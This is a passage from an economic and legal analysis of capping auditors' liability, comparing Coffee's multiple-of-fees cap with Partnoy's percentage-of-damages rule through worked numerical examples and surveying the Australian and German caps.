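The condition for acquiescence assumes that the auditor can avoid liability by refusing to sign. Under strict liability, an auditor that has already certified false accounts by mistake can no longer do so. Suppose it discovers in the third year that it missed a fraud in the first, and that investors' losses already exceed the cap. If it reports the fraud, it owes the whole cap. If it keeps quiet, it continues to collect fees and owes the cap only if someone else exposes the fraud. Raising the multiple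 does not help, because it also raises the amount the auditor owes if it reports the fraud.

Huang describes a similar effect in corporate crime, where employers that are strictly liable for their staff may be reluctant to report them. Lawmakers could respond by reducing what an auditor owes if it reports promptly. American banks already have a comparable incentive because, as Huang notes, reporting a suspicious transaction gives them immunity from liability for it. The reduction would have to be large to work. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, an auditor gains from reporting only if doing so cuts its payment by more than half, and by more still if it would also lose the client's fees.

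### Carelessness

A careless auditor saves the cost of the work it does not do. In Shavell's notation, *x* is its spending on care, *p(x)* the chance that it misses a fraud and *h* the harm. Assume for now that every missed fraud comes to light and that the client's damages equal *h*. The auditor with assets *A* then faces a total cost of

*x* + *p(x)* × *L*, where *L* = min(*h*, *m* × *F*, *A*)

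The auditor adds care until the last dollar spent reduces its expected liability by one dollar. At the socially optimal level of care, the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar. These levels are the same only if the liability for a failure, *L*, equals the harm it causes, *h*. If only some failures are detected, the auditor multiplies *L* by the probability of detection and takes even less care.

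The auditor in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of missing a fraud if it takes no extra care, 2 per cent if it spends $100,000 on extra care and 1 per cent if it spends $300,000. If a missed fraud now costs investors $50 million, society's expected cost, including the spending on care, is $2.5 million with no extra care, $1.1 million at the middle level and $800,000 at the highest, so the auditor ought to spend $300,000.

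| Cap | Auditor's assets | Most it can lose | Extra care it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | $300,000 |
| $30 million | $100 million | $30 million | $300,000 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $3 million | $3 million | none |
| $30 million | $3 million | $3 million | none |

A $10 million cap weakens care by the auditor with $100 million, because the cap is lower than both the harm and the auditor's assets. The $30 million cap leaves this auditor's care unchanged, but only because the auditor has just three levels of care to choose from. If it could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, it would spend a little less under that cap than under full liability. Neither cap makes a difference to the auditor with $3 million.

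If the cap is ten times the fee, the $10 million cap implies a fee of $1 million. If the fee were $300,000, the cap would be $3 million and even the richer auditor would take no extra care. But acquiescing to gain one year's fee would still break even at a 10 per cent chance of having to pay the cap. A low fee can therefore leave an auditor with an incentive to be honest but none to take extra care.

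For ordinary audits, this problem is smaller than it looks because companies with low audit fees are usually small, so careful work costs less and a failure does less harm. If the cost of care, the cap and the harm all shrink in proportion, the size of the fee again doesn't affect whether the penalty deters. That no longer holds when the fee is low for some other reason, as when an AI evaluator tests a powerful system free of charge.

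At the other extreme, a cap can be large in dollars but tiny compared with the harm. Suppose that doubling spending on care halves the chance of missing a fraud. The level of spending in the auditor's own interest then varies with the square root of *L*. In the $50 billion case, Coffee's cap is one five-hundredth of the loss, and the auditor would spend about 4.5 per cent of what would be best for society. A firm without the cap but with only $2 billion to lose would spend 20 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed relationship between care and risk, but the cap can substantially reduce care even when the full loss would bankrupt an uncapped firm.

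Coffee also recognised that liability achieves nothing where no reasonable audit could have found the fraud. In the formula, extra spending then leaves *p(x)* unchanged, so the auditor has no reason to spend more, however large *L* is. The liability only raises the fee, and the auditor in effect sells insurance. This may be too pessimistic over a longer period, because a strictly liable auditor has a reason to develop methods that would catch such frauds. It also has a reason to turn away clients whose records it cannot check, though neither response helps an auditor that has already signed.

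### The cap, the auditor's assets and insurance

The auditor's assets also limit the penalty for acquiescence. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a client, faces a $10 million cap and owns $3 million can lose only three years' fees. If acquiescing gains it one year's fee, its break-even probability is 33 per cent instead of 10. Raising the multiple would not change this unless someone else could pay the amount above $3 million.

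Insurance can make the larger sum collectable. Suppose the law sets a cap of $30 million and requires the auditor with $3 million to buy a policy for the other $27 million. If the insurer can see how much care the auditor takes, it charges $1.35 million for no extra care, $540,000 for the middle level and $270,000 for the highest. Adding the cost of care and the auditor's own expected losses brings the totals to $1.5 million, $700,000 and $600,000. The auditor chooses the highest level, as it would if it had $30 million of its own. If the insurer cannot see the care and charges the same premium regardless, only the auditor's own $3 million affects its choice, and it takes no extra care, although investors would recover more money than they would without the policy.

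Insurance is more of a problem when the auditor knowingly acquiesces in fraud. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, but under strict liability no court needs to decide whether the auditor knew about the fraud, so the insurer would have to prove it separately. If it could not, the auditor would pay only the uninsured share of the loss and any resulting increase in its future premiums. A large deductible reduces this problem.

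An auditor can also choose how much wealth to leave at risk. The model in Dye's *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (1995) predicts that when auditors gain the option to incorporate, the wealthiest will do so and take wealth out of their corporations, while the least wealthy will leave the market or earn less than before. A very large liability may therefore shrink the assets that are supposed to pay it. A modest cap reduces the incentive to withdraw wealth. An auditor with $100 million that faces a $50 billion claim protects every dollar it withdraws. With a $10 million cap, it would have to withdraw more than $90 million before it reduced what it could lose.

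The auditor's wealth also affects the fee. Dye's (1993) *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* models a market in which people who use the accounts have a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit is substandard. The fee reflects both the value of the audit's information and the value of this claim, which Dye calls an option value because the claim pays only if the audit is substandard. By this reasoning, a cap makes the claim less valuable and so lowers the fee. If the cap is a multiple of the fee, the cap then falls too. Lawmakers who chose a multiple based on the fees auditors charge under full liability would therefore get a lower cap than they expected.

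### How investors and clients respond

Several formal models of auditing consider how liability affects the decisions of investors or clients as well as the auditor's care. Schwartz (1997), in *Legal Regimes, Audit Quality and Investment*, studies how much investors put into a company when they can recover losses from its auditor. Strict liability with compensation for the actual loss leads them to invest too much, as Shavell's point about fully covered victims would suggest. Schwartz's solution keeps strict liability but sets damages independently of the amount actually invested, which leads the auditor to take the best level of care and investors to choose the best level of investment. In a laboratory test, subjects' choices mostly moved in the directions the model predicted but did not match the exact amounts it predicted.

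Coffee's rule has part of this property. Once losses exceed the cap, the auditor's payment no longer depends on how much investors lost, so a single large investor who adds another dollar bears all the extra risk. The effect is weaker when thousands of investors share a fixed sum in proportion to their losses. If a $20 million payment covers half of a $40 million loss, a small investor who puts in one more dollar can expect to recover about 50 cents of it, mostly from the other investors' shares. The payment must also be the right size to produce the best level of care, and a multiple of fees would be that size only by coincidence.

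Stricter liability may also make auditors reject risky clients. The auditing profession has long argued that heavy liability would leave risky companies without an auditor and therefore without capital. Laux and Newman (2010) argue in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* that the fee adjusts as well. In their model, the auditor assesses a client's riskiness before deciding whether to take it on. A company can pay its auditor more to accept the risk, because the audit lets it raise money from investors more cheaply.

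Suppose stricter liability raises the auditor's expected payments by $1 million, all of which goes to investors. If investors know this, they will pay about $1 million more for the company's shares, and the company can pass the money to the auditor in a higher fee. If lawyers and experts take $300,000 of the $1 million, investors will pay only $700,000 more, and a company that barely needed an audit may no longer find one worth buying. The effect on rejected clients depends partly on how much of each payment is lost in litigation. Strict liability with a simple cap could reduce that loss by avoiding disputes about fault. But this reasoning holds only if investors can price the auditor's promise correctly, which Coffee doubted they would do in a stock market bubble.

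Huang's model adds the costs that an audit imposes on the client. It has equal numbers of honest and dishonest companies, and each dishonest company would do $800 of harm. Light scrutiny catches half of the dishonest companies and heavy scrutiny catches three-quarters. The table shows the costs for one honest company and one dishonest company. The last column applies a cap of $400 to Huang's figures.

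| Scrutiny | Auditor's work | Clients' costs | Expected harm | Total for society | Auditor's total, full liability | Auditor's total, $400 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $400 |
| Light | $100 | $120 | $400 | $620 | $500 | $300 |
| Heavy | $220 | $220 | $200 | $640 | $420 | $320 |

Light scrutiny is best for society. A fully liable auditor chooses heavy scrutiny because it ignores what its checks cost the clients. With the $400 cap, it chooses light scrutiny, even though the cap covers only half of the harm. Any cap between $200 and $480 would have the same result, while a cap below $200 would lead the auditor to do no checks. So a cap below the harm can improve care by keeping an auditor from checking too much, provided lawmakers know roughly how large the clients' costs are.

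Huang reaches a similar conclusion about competing auditors. A dishonest company that one auditor rejects can try another, so a rejection sometimes only moves the fraud elsewhere. If each auditor catches half of the frauds, a rejection by the first prevents harm only half the time, and the ideal liability is half of the harm. In Huang's own formula, harm occurs only when both auditors miss the fraud. This fits two successive checks better than a second attempt after a rejection, but the best penalty is still lower than the harm.

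Huang nonetheless criticises Coffee's rule for raising penalties and so encouraging excessive scrutiny. That objection holds if the penalty is a flat charge that could exceed the client's damages, or if the rule is compared with the weaker liability auditors face now, but it does not apply to the insurance version, which can only reduce what a strictly liable auditor would otherwise pay. Huang also describes the penalty as based on the gatekeeper's annual revenue and objects that each additional honest client would increase it, but Coffee counts only the revenue from the client that did wrong.

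Lower penalties make it easier for a dishonest client to buy less scrutiny, a more serious difficulty that Huang acknowledges. In the numerical example, an auditor that does light checks under a $400 cap needs a fee of $150 per client to cover its costs, so the cap is about 2.7 times the fee. If the auditor would gain one year's fee by acquiescing, this cap deters it only when the probability of detection is above 37.5 per cent, whereas a cap of ten times the fee would deter it at any probability above 10 per cent. The cap that produces the right amount of checking may therefore be too low to keep the auditor honest.

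## A multiple of fees against a percentage of the damages

In 2001, three years before Coffee's article, Partnoy proposed another way to limit what a strictly liable auditor pays. The auditor would be responsible for a percentage of what the client pays investors, and the auditor and client would choose the percentage. Coffee objected that such a rule could bankrupt auditors and that the parties would choose too low a percentage. Partnoy replied in 2004, defending the percentage and raising several objections to a multiple of fees.

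### A share of the damages, set by contract

Under Partnoy's rule, an auditor and a company about to sell shares might agree that the auditor will bear 10 per cent of the company's liability for the sale. They disclose this figure to investors in advance. If the company's liability is $40 million, the auditor's share is $4 million. The auditor cannot escape liability by showing due diligence, so once investors have won or settled their case against the company, nobody has to litigate the auditor's conduct.

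The law would set a minimum, which Partnoy suggested could be either 1 to 5 per cent of the damages or the gatekeeper's own fee. The second option is the same as Coffee's cap with a multiple of one. Partnoy also applied the rule to investment banks and law firms, but each would answer only for its own part of the disclosure, so a law firm would not normally pay for false figures in the audited accounts. Some disputes would remain over which gatekeeper's promise covered which misstatement.

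Partnoy mainly wanted to save the cost of litigation. He accepted that gatekeepers might choose very low percentages. Even then, he thought, they would do some due diligence and investors would still rely on their reputations. Coffee wanted the threat of payment to change auditors' behavior, so a percentage that achieves Partnoy's aim may be much too low to achieve Coffee's.

Partnoy compared his rule to reinsurance, in which insurers pass part of their risks to other insurers. Reinsurance contracts divide risks by percentages and caps, and he thought auditors and clients could also use deductibles, or percentages that change with the size of the loss. He did not settle how much of its share an auditor could insure, because full insurance would remove the deterrent.

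Partnoy's 2001 article measures the auditor's share by the cash the company actually pays, so the auditor pays less when the company is insolvent. Suppose a court finds a company liable for $1 billion, but the company has only $50 million left. An auditor with a 10 per cent share would pay $5 million, rather than the $100 million it would pay if the share were based on the judgment. In 2004 Partnoy listed as an advantage of his rule that an auditor would still have assets after the fraud had destroyed its client's. Investors would get that advantage only if the percentage applied to what the company owed.

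Choi (1998) had earlier proposed, in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, that gatekeepers might choose their own liability. Under this "self-tailored liability", a certifier would tell the government what screening procedures it intended to follow and how accurate they would be. It could bind itself to those procedures for a fixed period, and allow the government to publish them and punish a breach. Choi preferred strengthening the market for certification to imposing gatekeeping duties directly. Where buyers could not tell good certifiers from bad ones, he wanted lawmakers to publish the certifiers' past records.

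Partnoy's auditor promises to pay money, while Choi's certifier promises to follow certain procedures. Enforcing the certifier's promise requires someone to find out whether it followed them. Partnoy objected that promises like the certifier's would be expensive to write and interpret, and even more expensive to litigate. He pointed to the SEC's Rule 176, which lists circumstances courts should consider when deciding whether an investigation was reasonable. In 2001 he knew of no court that had dismissed a claim because of the rule.

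He also doubted that gatekeepers would offer a range of procedures, because they had usually settled on a single standard when the law gave them a choice. They could do the same with his percentages. If every large auditor offered the legal minimum, investors could not use the figure to judge an auditor's confidence in a particular client.

### Whether auditors would compete over liability

Coffee gave three reasons for not leaving liability to contract: there were few large audit firms, investors might ignore liability during a bubble, and managers might prefer an auditor with little to lose. Partnoy replied to the first that a few large firms can still compete hard, for example on price. He thought the percentage would also give smaller firms something new to compete on. But a firm with $3 million of assets cannot credibly promise to pay 10 per cent of a $500 million liability. Partnoy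 himself wrote that there must be few gatekeepers so that each has enough assets at stake. Smaller auditors could therefore compete for large clients on the percentage only if they had insurance.

Partnoy argued that a rule that works in calm periods is worth having even if it fails in a bubble. He conceded that Coffee's rule might sometimes do better, because auditors' revenue rises late in a bubble, which would raise their expected liability.

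A company has some reason to want its auditor to accept a high percentage of the damages, because the company then pays less itself. Partnoy could not say whether bargaining between managers and auditors would raise or lower the percentage, and replied that self-interested managers are a problem for every liability rule.

The legal minimum therefore matters a lot, and the minimums he suggested are low. Suppose an auditor earns the average audit fee of $1.3 million from a client that later settles for $20 million. A share of 1 to 5 per cent of the settlement would cost the auditor between $200,000 and $1 million. That is less than one year's fee, so it could not deter the auditor from going along with the client to keep the fee, even if discovery were certain. The share would have to be 65 per cent to match a penalty of ten times the fee.

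The history of auditing partly supports Coffee's doubts. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) observes that the profession has long resisted any commitment to detect fraud. But it also suggests, when discussing rewards for good gatekeepers, that heavy regulation can keep useful kinds of contract from catching on. Auditors' past reluctance to promise more does not prove that they would refuse to compete once the law made all of them strictly liable.

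### The size of the harm

Partnoy objected that a multiple of fees does not depend on how much harm the client did, so an auditor would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones.

The complaint about small frauds depends on the charge being flat, and seems to fail if the auditor pays only up to its policy limit. The one about large frauds still holds, because the auditor pays nothing toward the part of a loss above the cap.

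Liability set at a percentage of the damages rises with the harm, but a 10 per cent share is only a tenth of it. The next table uses the same three levels of care as before, with a 5, 2 or 1 per cent chance of missing a fraud. It assumes that the auditor has ample assets and earns $1 million a year from the client, that every missed fraud is discovered, and that the damages equal the harm.

| Harm from a missed fraud | Best extra care for society | Extra care with a cap of ten times the fee | Extra care with a 10% share |
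|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | none |
| $50 million | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 million | $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The cap leads the auditor to take the right amount of care only for the smallest fraud, while the 10 per cent share does so only for the largest. Partnoy is right that liability set as a percentage of the damages rises with the harm, but the percentage has to be fairly large before it makes an auditor careful about ordinary frauds.

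Under a cap of ten times the fee, the auditor pays more than it would under a 10 per cent share until the damages reach 100 times the fee. For an auditor with the average fee of $1.3 million, that point is $130 million, or $26 million if the share is 50 per cent. Coffee's rule would be harsher on the auditor than a 10 per cent share in most cases, although his example of a $50 billion loss made the percentage look much harsher.

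### Measuring fees and measuring damages

Partnoy also thought revenue was hard to define. He asked whether it would be gross or net, which expenses would count and how many years the calculation would cover. Auditors would want a low figure and clients a high one, which would lead to costly bargaining over the definition.

Coffee's use of the highest annual revenue only partly solves this problem, because the auditor can still lower the cap by spreading its bills over several years. Suppose an auditor would normally bill $6 million for an engagement in one year. If it bills $2 million in each of three years instead, a cap of ten times the highest annual revenue falls from $60 million to $20 million, although the client pays the same total. Lawmakers could count the fees in the year the auditor did the work, but they would then need rules for deciding when it did the work.

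Someone also has to choose the multiple and keep it up to date. Partnoy feared that regulators would misunderstand the market or react too slowly when it changed, and preferred a percentage that the parties chose themselves. But lawmakers would still have to set the minimum percentage, and they could get that wrong too.

He said the percentage is simple to calculate because it requires only the amount of the settlement or judgment. But parties can manipulate that amount as well. A company might settle partly in its own shares, or its executives might pay some of the money, so the law or the contract would have to specify which payments count. Managers who negotiate a settlement would also be spending the auditor's money, since without an upper limit the auditor pays a percentage of every extra dollar they concede.

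Under Coffee's rule, an auditor knows from the start the most it can owe for a client, which makes the risk easier to insure. Partnoy answered that an auditor could reinsure its share above a certain amount. That would give it a similar limit, if someone would sell the cover at a reasonable price.

### What auditors would have paid

Coffee thought capping liability at a multiple of fees would bankrupt fewer auditors than setting it at a percentage of the damages, and would be easier to get through Congress. Partnoy replied with data on securities class actions from 2000 to 2002. The average settlement was $17.0 million in 2000, $14.7 million in 2001 and $24.3 million in 2002. The median was never above $6.8 million, so a few large cases pulled these averages up. The figures leave out the Cendant case, which settled for $3.5 billion. The next largest settlement was $490 million.

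Ten times the average audit fee of $1.3 million is $13 million. Partnoy compared this with average settlements of about $15 million to $25 million and concluded that Coffee's rule would roughly match the liability at the time.

This comparison understates what Coffee's rule would change for auditors. It sets the $13 million that an auditor alone could owe against the total that investors received in settlements. With a 10 per cent share, an auditor would have owed about $1.5 million to $2.4 million in an average case. Auditors also often had a good chance of owing nothing under the law of the time. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* notes that after a 1995 statute, investors had to establish a strong inference of fraudulent intent early in a case, and that courts made this especially hard against an auditor.

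Partnoy is right on the broader point that either rule can be cheap or expensive, depending on the number lawmakers choose. The rules differ in how they divide liability among cases. The table shows three invented settlements whose average ($22 million) and median ($6 million) are close to the real figures. In each, the client pays its auditor $1.3 million a year.

| Settlement | Auditor pays under a cap of ten times the fee | Auditor pays with a one-third share |
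|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| $6 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| $57 million | $13 million | $19 million |
| Total: $66 million | $22 million | $22 million |

Auditors pay the same total under both rules, but under the cap more of it goes toward small cases. In those cases the auditor covers the whole settlement, so the company that committed the fraud pays nothing unless the auditor can recover the money from it. Under the one-third share, the company must always pay two-thirds.

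These averages are only a rough guide. The 1,240 companies in the fee study were not necessarily like the ones that investors sued, and some companies paid their auditors tens of millions of dollars. Partnoy's comparison also assumes that clients that pay high fees tend to have large settlements. If they don't, some of the largest frauds will occur at companies whose fees produce a small cap.

Partnoy argued that liability for a percentage of the damages would not ruin auditors. He cited the law professor Donald Langevoort, who estimated in early 2003 that bankers' total expected liability from the recent frauds was $20 billion to $25 billion. Partnoy added that even the most aggressive estimates of all liability from the scandals were below $100 billion. Five per cent of the first estimate is about $1 billion, and five per cent of the second is less than $5 billion. He argued that the leading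 gatekeepers could have survived liability of these amounts.

Coffee worried that one client's fraud might bankrupt an auditor, and industry totals are little help in judging that risk. An auditor that owed 5 per cent of its client's liability would have to pay as much as the $625.3 million award against PwC in the Colonial Bank case only if that liability reached about $12.5 billion. Such a case would be very unusual, judging by the settlement data, but a percentage alone would not guarantee that the auditor survived it.

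### Charging a risky client more

Partnoy's remaining objection is that when an auditor raises its fee to cover extra risk, Coffee's rule also raises the cap on its liability. Auditors tend to charge every client for the average risk, but sometimes an auditor notices signs of trouble. Ernst & Young received warnings about an accounting scheme at the American company HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light, but its partners could not confirm the scheme. An auditor in that position might charge more.

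Let *C* be the yearly cost of the audit, apart from liability, and *r* the chance in any year that the client brings a claim the auditor must pay. As before, *m* is the multiple and *F* the fee. If every claim reaches the cap, the auditor breaks even when

*F* = *C* + *r* × *m* × *F*, which gives *F* = *C* / (1 − *r* × *m*)

Suppose the audit costs $1 million, the multiple is ten and the chance of a claim is 5 per cent. At a fee of $1 million, the cap is $10 million and the expected payment is $500,000. The auditor adds $500,000 to the fee, but this raises the cap by $5 million and the expected payment by another $250,000. Adding that $250,000 to the fee raises the expected payment by a further $125,000, and so on. The increases total $1 million, so the auditor breaks even at a fee of $2 million.

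| Yearly chance of a claim | Break-even fee, multiple of 5 | Break-even fee, multiple of 10 | Break-even fee, multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 × *C* | 1.11 × *C* | 1.25 × *C* |
| 2% | 1.11 × *C* | 1.25 × *C* | 1.67 × *C* |
| 5% | 1.33 × *C* | 2 × *C* | none |
| 9% | 1.82 × *C* | 10 × *C* | none |
| 10% | 2 × *C* | none | none |

If the cap is ten times the fee and the chance of a claim is 10 per cent, each extra dollar of fee adds a dollar of expected liability, so no fee is high enough to cover both that liability and the cost of the audit. A percentage of the damages avoids this problem because the liability does not rise with the fee. If the auditor bears 10 per cent of a client's $20 million in damages, a 10 per cent chance of a claim adds only $200,000 to the fee.

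Partnoy said there was evidence that gatekeepers adjust their prices to expected liability. He cited Dye's 1993 model of the audit market, which predicts such adjustments but does not measure them.

The table assumes that every claim reaches the cap. Under the insurance version of Coffee's rule, the auditor's payment stops rising once the cap exceeds the client's damages. Suppose the chance of a claim is 10 per cent and the damages would be $30 million. At a fee of $4 million, the cap is $40 million, so the auditor expects to pay 10 per cent of $30 million, or $3 million. The audit itself costs $1 million, so the auditor breaks even. It can therefore accept a very risky client, but only at the price a fully liable auditor would charge. With damages of $500 million, that price is $51 million, which few companies would pay.

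Whether this is a defect depends partly on whether auditors ought to accept such clients. Suppose access to public investors is worth $2.5 million to both the company and society. If the audit costs $1 million and there is a 10 per cent chance of a claim, the audit and the expected harm together cost society more than $2.5 million once the harm exceeds $15 million. An auditor under Coffee's rule would turn the company away at the same $15 million threshold. An auditor liable for 10 per cent of the damages would accept the company for a fee of $2.5 million or less until the damages reached $150 million.

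The percentage rule does better if the company can pay the other 90 per cent of the damages and its managers take that cost into account, because the company would then decide for itself that going public was not worthwhile. But a company exposed as a fraud often has little money left, and managers who plan a fraud may not expect to bear its costs. An auditor's refusal is useful in these cases, because a gatekeeper's job is to refuse to cooperate with wrongdoers.

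Honest companies can also look risky. A young company in a volatile business may be sued whenever its share price falls. If an auditor judges that 100 such companies each have a 10 per cent chance of facing a claim in a given year, about 90 of them will face none that year, but the auditor may turn all of them away. Coffee wanted the cap to spare honest clients the high fees of full liability. The cap does this for clients the auditor considers safe, but not for those it considers riskiest.

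Lawmakers could leave the extra charge for risk out of the fee base. With a 10 per cent chance of a claim and a multiple of ten, the auditor would then break even by charging twice the cost of the audit. But managers who wanted to bribe the auditor could call the bribe a charge for risk. Counting every payment in the fee base makes bribes expensive for the auditor to accept, but it also makes honest charges for risk expensive to accept, because outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

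It might be safer for the client to buy the extra cover directly from an insurer. The premium would not go to the auditor, so it would give the auditor no reason to keep quiet, and the insurer could assess the client for itself. But the insurer would bear the loss, so the auditor would have less reason to be careful.

Under Partnoy's rule, an auditor worried about a client can also insist on a lower percentage of the damages in its next contract. If the published figure fell from 10 per cent to 3, investors would have a useful warning. But the auditor would then have less at stake with the clients that most need checking.

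A refused client may also find a judgment-proof auditor. With a 10 per cent chance of a claim, an auditor with only $3 million of assets expects to pay at most $300,000, so it can break even on a fee of $1.3 million. To prevent this, the law would have to require every auditor to hold enough assets or insurance to cover its cap.

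## Liability caps that auditors already have

Several countries already limit how much an auditor can owe for a bad audit. Australia ties the limit to the fee, Germany sets fixed sums, and Britain lets a company and its auditor agree on a limit. These laws show how lawmakers have chosen the amount, who may claim and when the cap does not apply, but they show much less about strict liability, because nearly all of them require the claimant to prove that the auditor was at fault.

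### Australia's fee bands

Australia's caps were a response to the rising cost of professional insurance. The Professional Standards Councils (2021), which approve and supervise the schemes that set the caps, trace these schemes to a 1989 New South Wales government discussion paper. The paper led to that state's *Professional Standards Act 1994*, and the rest of the country later passed similar laws. The Act lets a professional association draw up a scheme that limits its members' liability. Before approving it, a council must consider past claims against the members, the cost of insurance and the position of people the limit might harm.

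The current scheme for chartered accountants runs from 13 July 2025 to 12 July 2030. The Australian Capital Territory's *Civil Law (Wrongs) Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand Professional Standards Scheme* (2025) sets these ceilings for audits, in Australian dollars. The last column compares each ceiling with the lowest and highest fees in its band.

| Fee for the audit | Most the auditor owes on one claim | Ceiling as a multiple of the fee |
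|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $2 million | more than 20 |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | $5 million | 50, falling to 17 |
| $300,000 to $500,000 | $10 million | 33, falling to 20 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $20 million | 40, falling to 20 |
| $1 million to $2.5 million | $50 million | 50, falling to 20 |
| $2.5 million or more | $75 million | 30, falling without limit |

Insolvency work and other services have the same bands, but their highest ceiling is $20 million. For any audit that costs less than $7.5 million, the audit ceiling is more than the ten times fees in Coffee's illustration. For more expensive audits it is less, and an auditor that charged $30 million would be liable for at most two and a half times its fee.

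The $2 million is also the minimum cap, so an auditor that charges $5,000 to check a small pension fund could owe 400 times its fee. The Act would have allowed a minimum as low as $500,000.

The bands create jumps in the cap that a plain multiple would avoid. Suppose an audit would normally cost $1.05 million and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a claim for $50 million or more. An auditor that cuts the fee to $999,000 gives up $51,000 but lowers its cap from $50 million to $20 million, which saves it $150,000 in expected liability.

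The Act provides a remedy for this kind of manipulation, but the accountants' scheme does not use it. A scheme may set the cap at a multiple of a "reasonable charge" for the work and add a minimum cap. To decide what is reasonable, a court considers the actual fee as well as the profession's usual scale or, if there is no scale, what a competent person would have charged. An auditor that underpriced its work would therefore not necessarily get a lower cap.

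The accountants' scheme defines revenue in a few lines, though Partnoy thought this would be hard. The fee is what the client paid for the services that gave rise to the claim, excluding taxes and disbursements, so consulting income does not raise the ceiling for an audit. For insolvency work, the scheme generally takes the highest annual total from the three previous financial years, which is close to Coffee's measure. Wide bands probably help, since a dispute over a few thousand dollars of fees seldom changes the ceiling.

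A more important difference is that Coffee's cap covers everything the auditor owes for one client's wrongdoing, while the Australian ceiling applies to each claim separately, even when many claims come from the same event. Suppose 40 investors each prove a separate loss of $3 million against an auditor that charged $200,000. Every claim is below the $5 million ceiling, so the auditor owes the full $120 million. Under Coffee's rule with a multiple of ten, it would owe $2 million in total. The Act treats people with a joint interest in a claim as one claimant, but this would not help an auditor facing the kind of mass claim that worried Coffee most, brought by thousands of investors who bought their shares separately.

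### Insurance as the price of the cap

An Australian accountant can rely on the cap only by showing the court an insurance policy that covers the liability up to that amount. Under the Australian Capital Territory's earlier version of the scheme, an accountant could combine insurance with business assets to reach that amount. If legal costs use up part of the policy, the accountant must pay the difference itself.

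This condition addresses the judgment-proof problem, because an auditor without insurance cover loses the cap. In a case that the Professional Standards Councils' *Judicial consideration* summarises, the accountants won, but the court concluded that their policies did not cover the liability in question, so the scheme would not have limited it. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *There's a new professional standards scheme in town*, adds that an accountant must expressly and promptly plead the cap in its defence.

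Losing the cap matters little to a judgment-proof accountant, but the accountants' association also requires participating members to hold insurance. It can exempt members who would suffer financial hardship, but they then lose the cap. According to CA ANZ's *Public consultation document*, fewer than five members had obtained an exemption during the scheme then in force. This is a mildly encouraging sign that accountants can afford the cover, although the figure excludes anyone who gave up public practice because of the cost.

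### What an Australian claimant has to prove

The scheme limits damages but does not create liability. A claimant must first win an ordinary civil case against the accountant, usually for negligence or breach of contract. The cap does not apply to fraud, dishonesty or breach of trust, or to claims for death or personal injury. Gross negligence is not one of the exceptions, so the cap still applies to it.

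In one partial exception to the need for fault, Australian law lets investors sue over misleading conduct in connection with financial products without proving that the defendant was careless or dishonest. An amending act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2004) allows professional standards schemes to limit what claimants recover for such conduct under section 1041H of the Corporations Act. The federal government must first prescribe the scheme, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement, Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes) Regulations 2025* (2025) covers the present one.

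This is the closest existing arrangement to Coffee's rule, but the claimant must still show that the auditor's own statement was misleading, whereas under Coffee's rule it is enough that the client's statement was. An audit report is also largely opinion, and an opinion that turns out to be wrong is not automatically misleading. A court is likely to ask whether the auditor had reasonable grounds for the opinion, which brings back much of the argument about whether the auditor took enough care.

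### Germany after Wirecard

Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code caps auditors' liability at fixed amounts, regardless of the fee or the size of the loss. Before 2021, as the Bundestag's research service explains, a negligent auditor owed at most €1 million per audit, or €4 million if the client's shares traded on a regulated market. The cap did not rise if several people had worked on the audit.

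Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. The €4 million cap was about 0.2 per cent of the missing money. BDO's *Das Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität* describes the 2021 reform as the legislature's reaction to the case. Most of the law took effect on 1 July 2021, and the Audit Committee Institute's *Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz* (2021) gives the final amounts.

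| Client | Old cap for negligence | New cap, ordinary negligence | New cap, gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with traded shares or bonds | €1 million or €4 million | €16 million | none |
| Other banks and insurers | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other companies | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

An auditor that intentionally breaches its duties has unlimited liability, whatever the client. For auditors of listed companies, gross negligence now removes the cap too. That is a larger change than the new €16 million cap, which would have been less than 1 per cent of Wirecard's missing cash.

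The German government's draft law would have removed the liability cap for gross negligence in every audit. The auditors' institute, IDW, objected that such liability would be impossible to insure and would make it harder to recruit good young auditors. Parliament kept unlimited liability for gross negligence only in audits of companies with traded securities. IDW had an obvious interest in the outcome and was making a prediction, so its objection is evidence of what auditors feared but only weak evidence of what would have happened.

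A fixed cap can also raise costs for firms that do no audits. The tax advisers' association, DStV (2021), opposed a proposal to double the lowest cap to €2 million because German law links the minimum insurance of many practices to that cap. Most of the practices required to insure were not registered to audit, but their minimum cover would have doubled too. The final figure of €1.5 million reduced this problem. A cap calculated from each client's fee would avoid it, as long as the insurance requirement were calculated the same way.

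German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for intentional wrongdoing, whereas Coffee's rule would cap both. Suppose an auditor earns €2 million a year from a listed client and knowingly signs false accounts. Suppose also that half of such frauds come to light, and that the company can prove intent in one in five of those and only ordinary negligence in another two in five. If the damages are €300 million and the auditor can pay them, its expected liability under German law is €33.2 million, nearly all of it from the cases where intent can be proved. Coffee's rule, with a cap of ten times annual fees, would give €10 million. If the damages are only €50 million, the German figure falls to €8.2 million, and Coffee's rule becomes the stronger deterrent. Leaving intentional wrongdoing uncapped therefore works best for very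 large frauds, provided that claimants can prove what the auditor knew and the auditor has the money.

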